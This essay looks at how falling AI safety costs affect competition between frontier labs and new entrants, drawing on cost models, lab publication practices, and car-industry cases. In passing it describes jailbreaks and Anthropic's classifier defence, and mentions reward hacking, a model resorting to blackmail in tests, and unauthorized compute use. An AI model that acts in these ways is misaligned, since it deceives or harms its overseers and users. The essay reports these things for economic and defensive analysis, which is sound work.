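# Do cheaper AI safety techniques widen or narrow the gap between large AI companies and new entrants?

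## What safety costs, and how a fall in cost reaches large and small developers

AI safety techniques make an AI system less likely to cause harm, or show how likely harm is. Developers filter dangerous material out of the text a language model learns from, train the model to refuse certain requests, use a second model to screen its inputs and outputs, and test it before release. All of this costs money, and one branch of research tries to reduce the cost. The usual argument for that research is that it makes developers more likely to adopt the techniques. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how writing about AI in the training text affects a model's behavior, argues that developers are more likely to adopt a technique when it is simple to build in and does little damage to the model's general abilities. A law that requires a cheap test would presumably also meet less resistance than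 one that requires developers to set up a new department.

When safety techniques become cheaper, developers do not necessarily all save the same amount. Policy researchers suspect that safety rules favor large firms. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026), a theoretical paper on the market for responsible AI, notes that the cost of complying with regulation can reinforce market concentration. Falling costs sometimes favor small firms, depending on which cost falls, for whom, and how the gap between large and small firms is defined.

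How much this matters depends on how hard the AI market is to enter for other reasons, which researchers dispute. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, a policy brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that large technology companies can use their hold on computing power, data, models and distribution to keep others out. Corrigan wants a contestable market, one that firms can enter and leave fairly easily and in which no single firm has outsized power. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, think the market for models is much healthier than Corrigan suggests. They grant that AI has roughly the cost structure of a railway, since training the world's best model is enormously expensive while answering one more question is cheap. But they point out that an equally good model is cheap to train six months later, and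 that several open developers keep releasing such models. If they are right about training, other fixed costs, including safety, make up a larger share of the cost of entry.

### Incumbents and entrants

An incumbent is a developer already at the frontier with a large user base, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. An entrant is a developer trying to compete with incumbents. Entrants include some rather different businesses.

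A new frontier laboratory trains its own models and runs them on its own service, so it has to pay for the same safety measures as an incumbent. An open-weight developer publishes its model's parameters for anyone to download, run and modify. It can filter training data and train the model to refuse harmful requests, but it cannot screen requests to copies on other people's machines. Whoever hosts a copy either pays for that screening or runs the model without it.

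Some firms build on another company's model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), a game-theoretic study of this kind of supply chain, uses the example of competing travel agencies whose chatbots might give unqualified legal advice about cancellations. An agency can train the model further on its own private data or pay the provider to do more safety training. Either way, the access fee already pays for part of the agency's safety.

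### The safety tax

The extra cost of making an AI system safe is usually called the safety tax, or alignment tax. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, credit the idea to the researcher Paul Christiano and define it as the marginal cost of deploying a system aligned with human values instead of an equivalent one that is not. *Alignment Tax*, markovial's encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, counts developers' time, extra computation and lost performance as well as money. According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, Christiano distinguished between getting people to pay the tax, through persuasion or coordination, and reducing it. Research on cheaper safety techniques takes the second approach.

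Jan Leike's *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* divides the cost of aligning a model into three kinds. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the researchers' time, computation and payments for human feedback that go into aligning the model. A time-to-deployment tax is the time needed to turn a pretrained model into one fit to release, during which the developer cannot sell it to willing customers.

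Researchers usually measure the performance tax as a drop in test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) writes it as Φ(before) − Φ(after), where Φ is the model's score on a set of general tests and "before" and "after" refer to safety training. Leike would rather convert the loss into computation, and so into money. If the safer model needs T% more computation per answer to get back to its old score, the tax is T%. Having the model answer every question twice and keeping the better answer is a tax of 100%. (Four answers to one question in ten comes to 40% in the post, though strictly it should be 30%, since the developer would have paid for the first answer anyway.)

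A drop in test scores doesn't measure how safe the model has become, so two developers can report the same tax for very different amounts of safety. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes fixing the safety target and measuring how much effort each model needs to reach it. In a reanalysis of public data on text classifiers built from Pythia, a family of open research models, the computation needed to bring the success rate of attacks under 10% grew as the 0.60 power of model size (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). A model ten times larger needed about four times the safety computation. If the total budget grows in proportion to model size, safety takes up a smaller share of it as models grow, and the share for a model one-hundredth the size is about six times as large.

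That result covers only one risk and one kind of model. A pilot on the Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, found an exponent near zero for correcting false answers, 0.48 for risky stated dispositions, and no clear result for flattery. Canale makes no claim about frontier models. Still, for a developer of small models, these results are a warning that whether a technique is cheap depends on the size of the budget.

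### Fixed costs and per-use costs

For competition between large and small developers, the most important distinction is between fixed costs, which do not depend on how much people use the system, and per-use costs, which recur with every request. Most safety techniques involve both, but one usually dominates.

Safety training is mostly a fixed cost. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fairly typical program, in which the developers of Beam, a language model, trained a second model from the same starting point on data about the principles it should follow, then merged this "safety teacher" with a more capable model. This training costs the same however many questions the finished model answers. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, Leike guessed that alignment came to between 5% and 20% of the development cost of GPT-3, the model underneath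 it. He thought most of that sum would have been the same for a model ten times larger or smaller, which is flatter than Canale's curve but supports the same conclusion. He also thought that in practice companies spend more on aligning their expensive models, because they can justify it. If training makes the model worse at something, however, this performance tax is a per-use cost, because the loss recurs with every answer.

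Data filtering is also a fixed cost, and it takes little computation. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), which tested filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models, puts its most thorough pipeline at less than 1% of training computation and a lighter version at 0.61%. The share may be lower for larger models. These percentages count only arithmetic operations, not the work of the people who decide what to filter.

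A safety classifier is a model that reads requests or answers and flags those that break a policy. Building one is a fixed cost, and running it is a per-use cost that has fallen sharply. *Exstill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's overhead fell from 23.7% to about 1% of computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes small classifiers that read a model's internal activity and outperform language-model classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But not everything in this category is getting cheaper. OpenAI now monitors all tool-using work by its Astra model in external deployment for signs of misalignment, and according to *Exstill*, the company describes the computing cost as significant.

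Developers don't have to pay a per-use safety cost on every use, either. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* suggests reserving expensive safety measures for the few actions that could end in catastrophe, which works if the developer can identify those actions. Making 0.1% of actions a hundred times as expensive adds only about 10% to the total cost.

Evaluation and red-teaming are fixed costs for each version of a model. In red-teaming, people or other AI systems deliberately try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weaknesses. Running a published test can be very cheap. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test for AI agents that help with everyday tasks, put seven models through about 1,000 task runs each, at an estimated $50 to $500 per model. That cost depends on the number of tasks and the model's rates, not on how much traffic the model gets.

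General tests of what agents can do give an idea of how high evaluation costs can get. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the average cost of one evaluation ranged from $13 on the cheapest benchmark to over $450 on the most expensive, and the researchers skipped one model there because they expected it to cost about $20,000. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts a single pass of one model over one benchmark at more than $2,200 and notes that a development cycle can involve dozens of passes.

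"Fixed" here means that the cost does not vary with traffic, though it may be one-off or ongoing. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) observes that people sometimes talk about solving the alignment problem, after which the spending could stop, and sometimes about a tax that takes a steady share of resources forever. He tries to reconcile the two by letting the tax vary with how capable the technology is. A company that releases several models a year repeats safety training and evaluation for each one, so its fixed cost is easiest to treat as an annual figure.

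### A worked example

Put the two kinds of cost together and the safety cost of one unit of service is

F/q + v

where F is the fixed cost, q the number of units served in the period, and v the per-use cost of each unit.

Suppose, for illustration, that the fixed cost F is $10 million a year for both an incumbent and an entrant, such as a new frontier laboratory. The incumbent serves 10 billion requests a year and the entrant serves 100 million. Both also pay a variable cost v of $0.50 per thousand requests. The fixed cost per thousand requests is $1 for the incumbent and $100 for the entrant, so their totals are $1.50 and $100.50.

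| Safety cost per 1,000 requests | Incumbent | Entrant | Difference | Ratio of fixed parts | Ratio of totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $1.50 | $100.50 | $99.00 | 100 to 1 | 67 to 1 |
| F halves for both | $1.00 | $50.50 | $49.50 | 100 to 1 | about 50 to 1 |
| v halves for both | $1.25 | $100.25 | $99.00 | 100 to 1 | 80 to 1 |
| F halves for the incumbent alone | $1.00 | $100.50 | $99.50 | 200 to 1 | about 100 to 1 |
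| A stricter standard doubles F for both | $2.50 | $200.50 | $198.00 | 100 to 1 | 80 to 1 |

When the fixed cost F halves for both firms, each saves $5 million a year. That saving is $50 per thousand requests for the entrant, which has less traffic, and 50 cents for the incumbent. The difference between their fixed costs per request also halves, but the entrant's is still a hundred times the incumbent's, because the ratio depends only on the two firms' request volumes.

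When the classifier's cost per request, v, halves, both firms save 25 cents per thousand requests, so the difference between their costs per request stays the same. Over a year, the incumbent saves $2.5 million and the entrant $25,000. The ratio of the entrant's total cost per request to the incumbent's rises from 67 to 80, because the saving is a sixth of the incumbent's cost but a tiny share of the entrant's. Cheaper classifiers therefore appear to favor incumbents if the gap is measured as a ratio, but appear neutral if it is measured as a difference.

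If an incumbent halves its own fixed cost and keeps the method secret, the difference in unit cost widens by 50 cents. Even if all of its safety work became free, the difference would reach only $100.50, because the incumbent was paying $1.50 to begin with. In this example, secrecy does little harm to an entrant's relative cost. Any harm would come from withholding a saving the entrant could have had, or from effects other than unit cost.

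A stricter standard raises F, and doubling F costs the entrant another $100 per thousand requests. Rules that tighten as techniques get cheaper can therefore undo the gain.

F also depends on the type of entrant. A firm that builds on the incumbent's model might need to spend only $100,000 on fixed safety work. At 100 million requests a year, that is $1 per thousand requests, the same as the incumbent's fixed cost, but the firm also pays whatever the incumbent charges for access. An open-weight developer may not know q, the number of requests, because other people serve them.

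### The smallest volume at which entry pays

"The gap" can mean the difference between large companies' and entrants' costs, the ratio of those costs, or how big an entrant has to get before its business is viable.

Let m be the margin on each unit: the price minus all per-use costs, v included. Serving q units leaves m × q to set against fixed costs. The entrant recovers its fixed safety cost only if m × q is at least F, so the smallest volume that will do is

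q = F/m

An entrant has other fixed costs, mainly training. If these total K, the full requirement is (K + F)/m, and safety accounts for F/m of it.

At a margin of $20 per thousand requests, the minimum volume, F/m, is 500 million requests a year, five times the entrant's 100 million. Halving F lowers the minimum to 250 million, and doubling F raises it to a billion. Halving v adds only 25 cents to the margin, which lowers the minimum to about 494 million. If competition passes that saving on to customers, the minimum stays at 500 million. A saving that only an incumbent gets doesn't change the minimum unless the incumbent responds by cutting its price.

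So the same technique can narrow the gap by one measure and leave it unchanged by another. Cheaper fixed work halves the difference and the minimum volume, but the ratio of the fixed parts stays at 100 to 1. Cheaper per-use work leaves the difference unchanged, makes the ratio of total costs look worse, and slightly lowers the minimum volume.

The minimum volume is probably the most important of these measures. The entrant's $100 per thousand requests is an average, and it doesn't mean the entrant has to charge $99 more than the incumbent, because no price it sets will change what it has already spent on fixed costs. The fixed cost determines whether the firm should enter the market in the first place.

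Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, prove a version of this in a somewhat different setting. Their model has a deployer, a firm that adapts a developer's model for its own users and chooses between an incumbent's model and an entrant's. Suppose the deployer also bears a resource cost a on every unit and a fixed operating cost F in each period, both the same whichever supplier it picks. Its best attainable profit is

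D(θ − a − w)²/4c − F

where θ is revenue per unit of use, w the license fee, c the scale of adaptation costs, and D a measure of how easy the supplier's model is to adapt. When the deployer compares the two suppliers, F appears on both sides and cancels. The per-unit cost a does not cancel. It lowers the return on every unit and can change which strategy is best for the incumbent. F matters only if it is large enough to push the profit below zero, in which case the deployer does not operate at all.

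An extension of the model gives the rival developer a fixed cost of entry, and the same logic applies. The rival enters only if it would win the deployer and earn more than the entry cost. If that cost is high enough, entry is never profitable. In an intermediate range, the incumbent can hold back just enough documentation and tooling to make entry unprofitable, and then charge its high fee. A fall in fixed costs could therefore help an entrant in two ways, by making entry feasible and by weakening one of the incumbent's means of preventing it. These fixed costs are not specifically safety costs, but the model's results don't depend on what the money is spent on. Tsoy reaches a related conclusion about safety itself, that a strict minimum safety level lowers profits and can drive a model provider out of the market.

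### Quality, trust and rivals

The worked example assumes that both firms spend the same F and get the same safety for it, but they may not choose to. In Tsoy's model, the safety-related cost of each unit falls with the amount of safety training data, as b/n^β, where n is the effective number of data points, b is the size of the penalty, and β is how quickly the AI model learns. The firm pays for the data up front, while accidents grow in proportion to use, so a firm with more traffic benefits more from each data point.

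For a single firm, ignoring competitors and with β set to 1, the amount of data that minimizes total cost grows with the square root of traffic. A firm with a hundred times the traffic of another buys ten times the data, so it has a tenth of the accident cost per request and spends a tenth as much on data per request. If data gets cheaper, both firms buy more in the same proportion, and the larger firm keeps its tenfold advantage in safety. This simplifies the model, in which the downstream firms have identical costs, compete with one another and bargain with the provider over fees. But it suggests that comparing costs at equal F leaves out part of the incumbent's advantage, which is a better product.

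Trust may instead favor newcomers. In *Safety vs. Performance*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt (2024) assume that a well-known company suffers reputational damage from safety lapses that a newcomer would survive. Each company has a stock of data and decides how much of it to label for performance and how much for safety. Because the two aims conflict, the incumbent's stricter safety requirement lowers its performance. They then calculate a market-entry threshold, the smallest amount of data with which a newcomer can outperform the incumbent without damaging its own reputation. The threshold is finite even when the incumbent has unlimited data. When the incumbent's data is limited, the threshold grows as a power of the size of the incumbent's dataset. With parameters suggested by research on language models, the exponent falls from 1 to 0.75 to 0 as that dataset gets larger.

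In the model, the threshold rises as safety and performance conflict less, and as the newcomer's safety limit approaches the incumbent's. A technique that made AI safer with almost no loss of performance would therefore remove some of newcomers' advantage, because safety would no longer slow the incumbent down. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the public forgives newcomers, which may be true of consumers trying out a chatbot. A bank or a hospital might well trust an unknown supplier less, and the entrant would then have to spend more on safety than the incumbent to win the same contract.

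Rivals also react. An incumbent that alone halves its fixed cost could pass the whole $5 million on as a price cut of 50 cents per thousand requests. If the entrant had to match it, its margin would fall from $20 to $19.50 and its minimum volume would rise from 500 million requests to about 513 million. This effect is small, but skipping safety work could have a larger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and Leike thinks that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive where customers can switch models easily. In his example, OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with conservative safeguards that hindered some legitimate uses, while Stable Diffusion and Midjourney launched with fewer safeguards and were more widely adopted, although he notes that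 the products also differed in other ways.

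## Safety methods that companies keep to themselves

In the worked example, an incumbent that halved its own safety costs and told nobody gained only 50 cents per thousand requests on its rival. The case that private methods widen the gap therefore needs more than that saving. Roughly, it requires that a large developer finds a way to make its models safer that also lowers its costs or improves the product, and that it keeps the method secret. It also requires that rivals cannot soon work the method out, and that until they do, the advantage is big enough to win customers or deter newcomers. There is fairly good evidence that companies hold safety work back, but much weaker evidence that doing so gives them a lasting lead.

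### What the laboratories publish

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay, uses the term "safety hoarding" for a company holding back important safety research for commercial reasons. The essay draws on public statements and on conversations with current and former employees. It expresses confidence that the leading laboratories keep some safety research internal, but much less confidence about why.

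People who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how much of its safety work it publishes. In a July 2025 account of working there, Calvin French-Owen wrote that many people build safety systems, mostly against practical risks such as hate speech, bioweapons and prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that a model reads), and that most of this work goes unpublished. Leo Gao, a researcher at the company, says that it publishes most of its research on existential risk, the risk to humanity's survival. Steven Adler, a former employee, met resistance to publishing on that subject in several projects, and Gao grants that his experience may be unusual. A former policy researcher said that approval to publish had become harder to get over the years, particularly for papers that described a problem without a solution. If French-Owen and Gao are both right, most of the safety work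 that OpenAI withholds is practical work that a new entrant would need to run a service.

Google DeepMind has a more formal policy. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, so that competitors would not benefit from them. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, recounts that researchers found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. Former researchers also told the Financial Times that DeepMind had grown wary of papers that made its Gemini models look less capable or safe than their rivals. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to wider research. The embargo covers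 generative AI in general, so it is weak evidence of how DeepMind treats safety papers in particular, but reluctance to expose product weaknesses probably affects many of them. Writing in August 2026, Nolan reports no loosening of the rules and continuing friction with researchers who had joined to do open-ended science.

Anthropic seems to be the most willing of the three laboratories to publish, though the evidence is thin because it comes from two unnamed employees. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports that in late 2023 a prominent member of Anthropic's technical staff said the company published safety research even when this hurt it commercially, but did not publish everything. A lead researcher said more recently that staff were "generally very free to publish things" and weighed a paper's usefulness against the work of writing it. All three laboratories have also published major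 safety work, including Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method for training a model to follow written principles. The essay suggests comparing each laboratory's output of safety papers with its other papers over time, which would be better evidence than testimony.

### Why companies hold work back

Several of the motives the essay proposes fit the argument for a widening gap. Corporate customers care about safety and reliability, so a company may want to be known as the only safe laboratory. A method that prevents reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task without doing it, also makes the product more useful, so the company may not want its rivals to have it. A company that expects stricter laws may also keep a method private, because it could gain customers if it can comply at once and others can't. It might also delay a paper until the public worries more about AI, when the same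 result would earn it more credit.

Companies may also keep safety work private when they have no cheaper method to protect. A company might hide a technique that is too expensive to use because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company wasn't using it. It might also hide an unsolved problem because the problem looks bad. A reader commenting on the essay pointed to the hostile press that Anthropic received after publishing tests in which its model Claude resorted to blackmail. If Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt are right that well-known companies have more reputation to lose, incumbents have a stronger reason than new entrants to keep such findings private.

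The author thinks most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished for mundane reasons. Writing a good paper takes a lot of effort, staff are under pressure to release the next model, and much safety work is engineering that nobody regards as a discovery, although many small improvements can add up. The reason hardly matters for competition, because an entrant that needs a method lacks it whether the incumbent kept it secret deliberately or was too busy to write it up.

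Companies may also withhold research to prevent misuse, which can look like commercial secrecy from outside. A company that has found a way around the safeguards of a released model has good reason not to publish instructions. According to the essay, there is also a case for holding back research that would speed up AI development generally, early results that people would probably misread, and accounts of bad AI behavior that might enter the training text of later models and teach them to behave that way. But the same paper can be both dangerous and valuable. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, may reveal how to make the model more efficient. A company that keeps such a result private to avoid speeding up its rivals can still use it.

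Fear of misuse is a reason not to publish a defense, but it is a poor reason to withhold it from another responsible developer. In March 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed an agreement, arranged by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, the public description of the agreement does not appear to cover countermeasures. Such an agreement also leaves out companies that have not signed, so even well-meant sharing among incumbents could increase their lead over newcomers.

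### Safety as a competitive asset

Research on self-driving cars offers better evidence that companies treat safety knowledge as an asset. *My Precious Crash Data* (Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examines why companies rarely share records of crashes and near-crashes beyond what the law requires. In 2023, the team interviewed twelve people from twelve organizations, six in the traditional car industry and six in specialized self-driving technology. Most were engineers or researchers, and all worked with large-scale driving data. The interviews covered how people handled the data, what they thought about sharing it and what they would like to change. Two team members coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

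The interviewees agreed that sharing would be useful. One described autonomous cars all over the San Francisco Bay Area that "just collect the same data over and over". They did not see privacy or the volume of data as a decisive obstacle, because their companies already blurred faces and could reduce the amount of data. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that privacy may sometimes be an excuse for not sharing.

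The interviewees worried that the data would reveal their companies' methods. A collection of crash records shows which situations a company counts as dangerous, how it prepares data for its models and where its cars still fail. It can also raise questions about legal liability. Much of the work is finding the dangerous moments in large amounts of ordinary driving, and several interviewees said that identifying a problem could take longer than solving it. The interviewees therefore regarded the resulting data as their company's property, even though they considered road safety a public good. One called data "the new gold", because the first company to develop a solution would be the first to market. Another's company had brought its data labeling in-house, with a team of 600 to 700 people.

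The researchers recruited a small, Western sample through their own professional networks. They recorded what employees believe about a competitive advantage, but nobody measured whether the advantage exists. One interviewee said, "Everybody thinks they have a unique competitive advantage." They could all be right if each company leads in something different, but then each would also have something to gain from the others.

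AI laboratories differ somewhat from self-driving car companies. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that car buyers already demand safety, and that a self-driving company can't deploy its cars until it has shown they are safe, which is not true of language models. The car companies also mainly guard data, which a rival might need even if it knew the method.

According to one argument, companies that build language models gain by sharing safety work even while they hide their work on capabilities. If ChatGPT can't solve a client's problem, Anthropic can win the client by showing that Claude can. But if ChatGPT blackmails a client, Anthropic will struggle to show that Claude wouldn't, because such events are rare, and the client may give up on AI altogether. Competitors can therefore lose business when one company has a safety failure, so they have a reason to give it the remedy.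 By the same reasoning, companies will spend too little on safety, because competitors receive much of the benefit without paying for it. Car safety has a precedent for sharing. Sandhaus and colleagues recall that Volvo gave up its patent on the seat belt so that other manufacturers could use the design.

This argument works better for rare, frightening failures than for everyday ones. Customers can ask two chatbots the same harmless question, and if only one answers, they don't much care whether the other was unable or unwilling. They pay for fewer wrong refusals and greater reliability, so a company with a better way of providing them has an ordinary commercial reason to keep it secret.

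Customers have much less reason to pay for a lower chance of catastrophe. A commenter on the essay compared the problem to greenhouse gas emissions. The client bears only a tiny share of any extra risk its supplier creates, so it cares too little. Even a perfectly altruistic client would have no reason to reward secrecy, because the supplier could reduce the risk further by publishing its method. Hiding this sort of safety method therefore wins no customers. The testimony from OpenAI roughly fits this division, with practical work kept internal and most work on existential risk published, although Adler's experience counts against it.

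The two overlap, however. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorized tasks is a warning sign of worse behavior, and it also raises the customer's bill. Regulation can also change which methods companies keep secret. Once a law requires every developer to guard against some catastrophic risk, they all have to pay to do so, and a company that finds a cheaper method has a commercial reason to hide it.

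### How long a secret lasts

A secret method is an advantage only while rivals lack it, and people who change jobs take what they know with them. The essay quotes a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, who said that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, which uses public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten AI companies. Of those who left DeepMind in the preceding year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The figures cover technical staff of all kinds, so they show that safety methods could spread this way, but not that they did.

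Most of this informal diffusion is between large companies, but some people leave to found new laboratories. David Silver, who helped create the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, and Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou left to found Reflection AI. Such entrants probably start with much of an incumbent's unwritten knowledge. An open-weight developer on another continent may get much less of it, and *On closed-door AI safety research* questions whether informal diffusion reaches laboratories in China.

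DeepMind has tried to slow staff departures. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that keep some senior researchers on paid leave for a year before they can work elsewhere. Secrecy may also drive people out. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's trouble keeping staff coincided with its tighter publication rules. DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. But current and former staff also blamed competitors' pay, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, and low morale, so publication policy can explain only part of the fall.

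Rivals can also reinvent a method, which ends the incumbent's lead but means paying for research that somebody had already done, much like the car companies recording the same streets. According to the essay, this could have a benefit, because a company that has to build its own safety team may understand the methods better and apply them more carefully. For an entrant, however, that team is another fixed cost to spread over a small number of requests.

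How much a new laboratory loses depends on how long the method stays secret. Suppose a method would cut the laboratory's fixed safety cost from $10 million to $5 million a year, and the company that invented it publishes after six months. The delay costs the laboratory $2.5 million, which is more than the $2 million a year it earns on 100 million requests at the margin assumed earlier, $20 per thousand. If the method is never published and the laboratory can't reinvent it, the laboratory loses $5 million every year and needs twice as many requests to cover its safety costs as it would with the method. A firm that builds on the incumbent's model loses much less, because it gets some of the benefit through the model without knowing how the method works.

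Publishing a safety method doesn't change the incumbent's costs, so it gains from secrecy only if the entrant stays out of the market or ends up with a worse product. A company that deliberately hides a method is therefore more likely to be protecting its product, its reputation or its readiness for regulation than to be protecting a cost saving.

### Honda's CVCC engine

Entrants can also keep methods private. If the entrant in the worked example halves its fixed cost and the incumbent does not, the difference in safety cost per thousand requests falls from $99 to $49. The same discovery by the incumbent would barely change the difference. Private methods would therefore widen the gap in general only if incumbents made most of the discoveries, which seems plausible given their resources but is not guaranteed.

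The car industry of the 1970s, where the harm to the public was air pollution, provides a counterexample. American law required cars of the 1975 model year to emit at least 90% less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons than 1970 models. *Decision of the Administrator* (1973), a ruling by the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), lists American Motors, Chrysler, Ford, General Motors and International Harvester as applicants for a suspension of the standards, which the law allowed for one year only. According to Time's *Honda Comes Clean*, the large manufacturers had persistently argued that they could not meet the limits in time.

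Honda began making four-wheeled vehicles only in 1963. Its share of the Japanese passenger car market in the mid-1960s was under 5%, according to *Honda Motor Company's CVCC Engine*, a case study by Abernathy and Ronan (1980) for the US Department of Transportation. Its managers came to believe the company needed a significant innovation to survive against Toyota and Nissan, which had more money and a wider range of models.

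Honda started from other people's knowledge. According to the company's own history, *Introducing the CVCC / 1972*, one of its engineers joined a month-long industry tour in 1966 that included research laboratories at General Motors, Ford and Chrysler. Honda then set up an air pollution laboratory of about thirty people, who at first could measure only carbon monoxide and had to ask what the other pollutants were. They settled on a principle called charge stratification, which was about fifty years old. Texaco and Ford had developed advanced experimental engines of this type but had never put them into production.

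In Honda's version, each cylinder has a small extra chamber around the spark plug. The carburetor feeds a rich mixture, about four parts air to one part fuel, into the small chamber and a lean mixture, about 20 to 1, into the main one. The spark lights the rich mixture, which lights the lean one. The fuel burns more slowly, more completely and at a lower peak temperature, which reduces carbon monoxide, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides together. The engine met the 1975 limits without a catalytic converter, an add-on device that many in the industry thought unavoidable.

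Honda was still applying for patents when it announced the engine in February 1971, so it kept the design secret. Its engineers chose the name CVCC, for Compound Vortex Controlled Combustion, partly because it didn't reveal how the engine was built. They presented the full design in October 1972, with about 230 patent applications pending. That December the EPA tested the engine, and it became the first to pass the 1975 requirements. Time reported that Honda then told the agency it no longer wanted a postponement.

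Engineers in Detroit objected that the engine would use too much fuel, lack power and be hard to adapt to large V-8s. Abernathy and Ronan recount that tests by the EPA, Honda and others disproved this. The engine went on sale in the Honda Civic, in Japan in 1973 and in the United States in 1975, and by 1977 Honda's passenger car production had risen by more than 245% from its 1972 level. Clean exhaust may not have been the main reason, since fuel prices were rising and from 1974 to 1977 the EPA rated cars with this engine best for estimated mileage among the 300 it tested. Buyers were paying for lower fuel bills, though their cars also made the air cleaner for everyone else. An AI safety method that didn't also benefit the customer might not sell as well.

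Honda's founder had a policy of making emission controls available to other companies. Toyota, a much larger competitor, was the first to license the engine, and other Japanese and American manufacturers followed with proposals. Because Honda held patents, it could explain the engine publicly and still control who used it. A company that relies on secrecy loses control of its method once it explains it.

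Honda was also an unusually strong newcomer. It had been the world's largest motorcycle manufacturer since 1960, had built racing engines, and funded a research subsidiary with its own management and budget. Its nearest equivalent in AI would be a rich technology company entering from a neighboring field. A start-up with only a clever method would have a harder time.

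## What a published method still requires: data, traffic and red-teaming

When a laboratory publishes a safety method, any rival can usually use it immediately without paying a licence fee. How much a newcomer gains depends on what else it needs to make the method work.

### Complementary assets and absorptive capacity

Teece, in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, asks why inventors so often lose the market to others. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner and introduced it in the United States in 1973, but lost the lead within six years and left the business within eight. In Teece's account, an invention is knowledge of how to do something better, and a company almost always needs complementary assets, such as manufacturing, marketing and after-sales service, to profit from it. Some of these assets are generic, like most of the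 equipment in a running-shoe factory, and need little adapting to the invention. Others are specialized, because the asset depends on the invention or the invention depends on the asset. If the dependence runs both ways, they are cospecialized, like Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops that could service it.

When patents or secrecy protect an invention, the inventor has time to acquire the other assets the invention needs. If rivals can copy it easily and the industry has settled on a basic design, the profit goes to whoever has those assets or can get them on good terms. A published safety method is very easy to copy, so Teece's theory suggests that publication will help other large developers first, and entrants only if the assets the method needs are mostly generic.

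A lack of knowledge can be an obstacle too. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define a firm's absorptive capacity as its ability to recognize the value of outside information, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and that firms often acquire it as a by-product of their own research. They cite a study in which students learned the programming language LISP much more effectively if they already knew Pascal. Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had argued that if a firm has to do research in order to learn from others, spillovers, the benefits it gets from other firms' research without paying for it, may encourage it to do more. Economists had usually expected spillovers to discourage research.

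Latecomers may struggle to build absorptive capacity, the ability to use outside knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal doubt that a firm can simply buy it by hiring people or consultants, because much of the necessary knowledge concerns the firm's own products and routines. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never catch up, which they call lockout. But they add that a firm needs less prior research of its own when the outside knowledge is easier to learn, and none if anyone can use that knowledge without special expertise.

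### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a good test of both ideas, because Anthropic cut their running cost to about a twenty-fifth of what it was and published how. They guard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. The main concern is a universal jailbreak, which works on the great majority of questions in a dangerous field such as chemical weapons.

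Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, first wrote a constitution, a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's announcement of the method, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example that recipes for mustard are permitted and recipes for mustard gas are forbidden. The researchers then had a language model without safety training write questions in every category, together with harmful and harmless answers. To produce more examples, they had models translate these, paraphrase them and rewrite them in the style of known attacks.

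They trained two classifiers on this synthetic data, one to check the user's request and one to check the model's answer. After each token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes, the second classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off. When a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the constitution and generate new data.

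An early prototype resisted attacks well but refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. For the next version, the researchers greatly extended the list of permitted content and built both classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. In automated tests, this version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but the increase was not statistically significant.

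### How the cost fell

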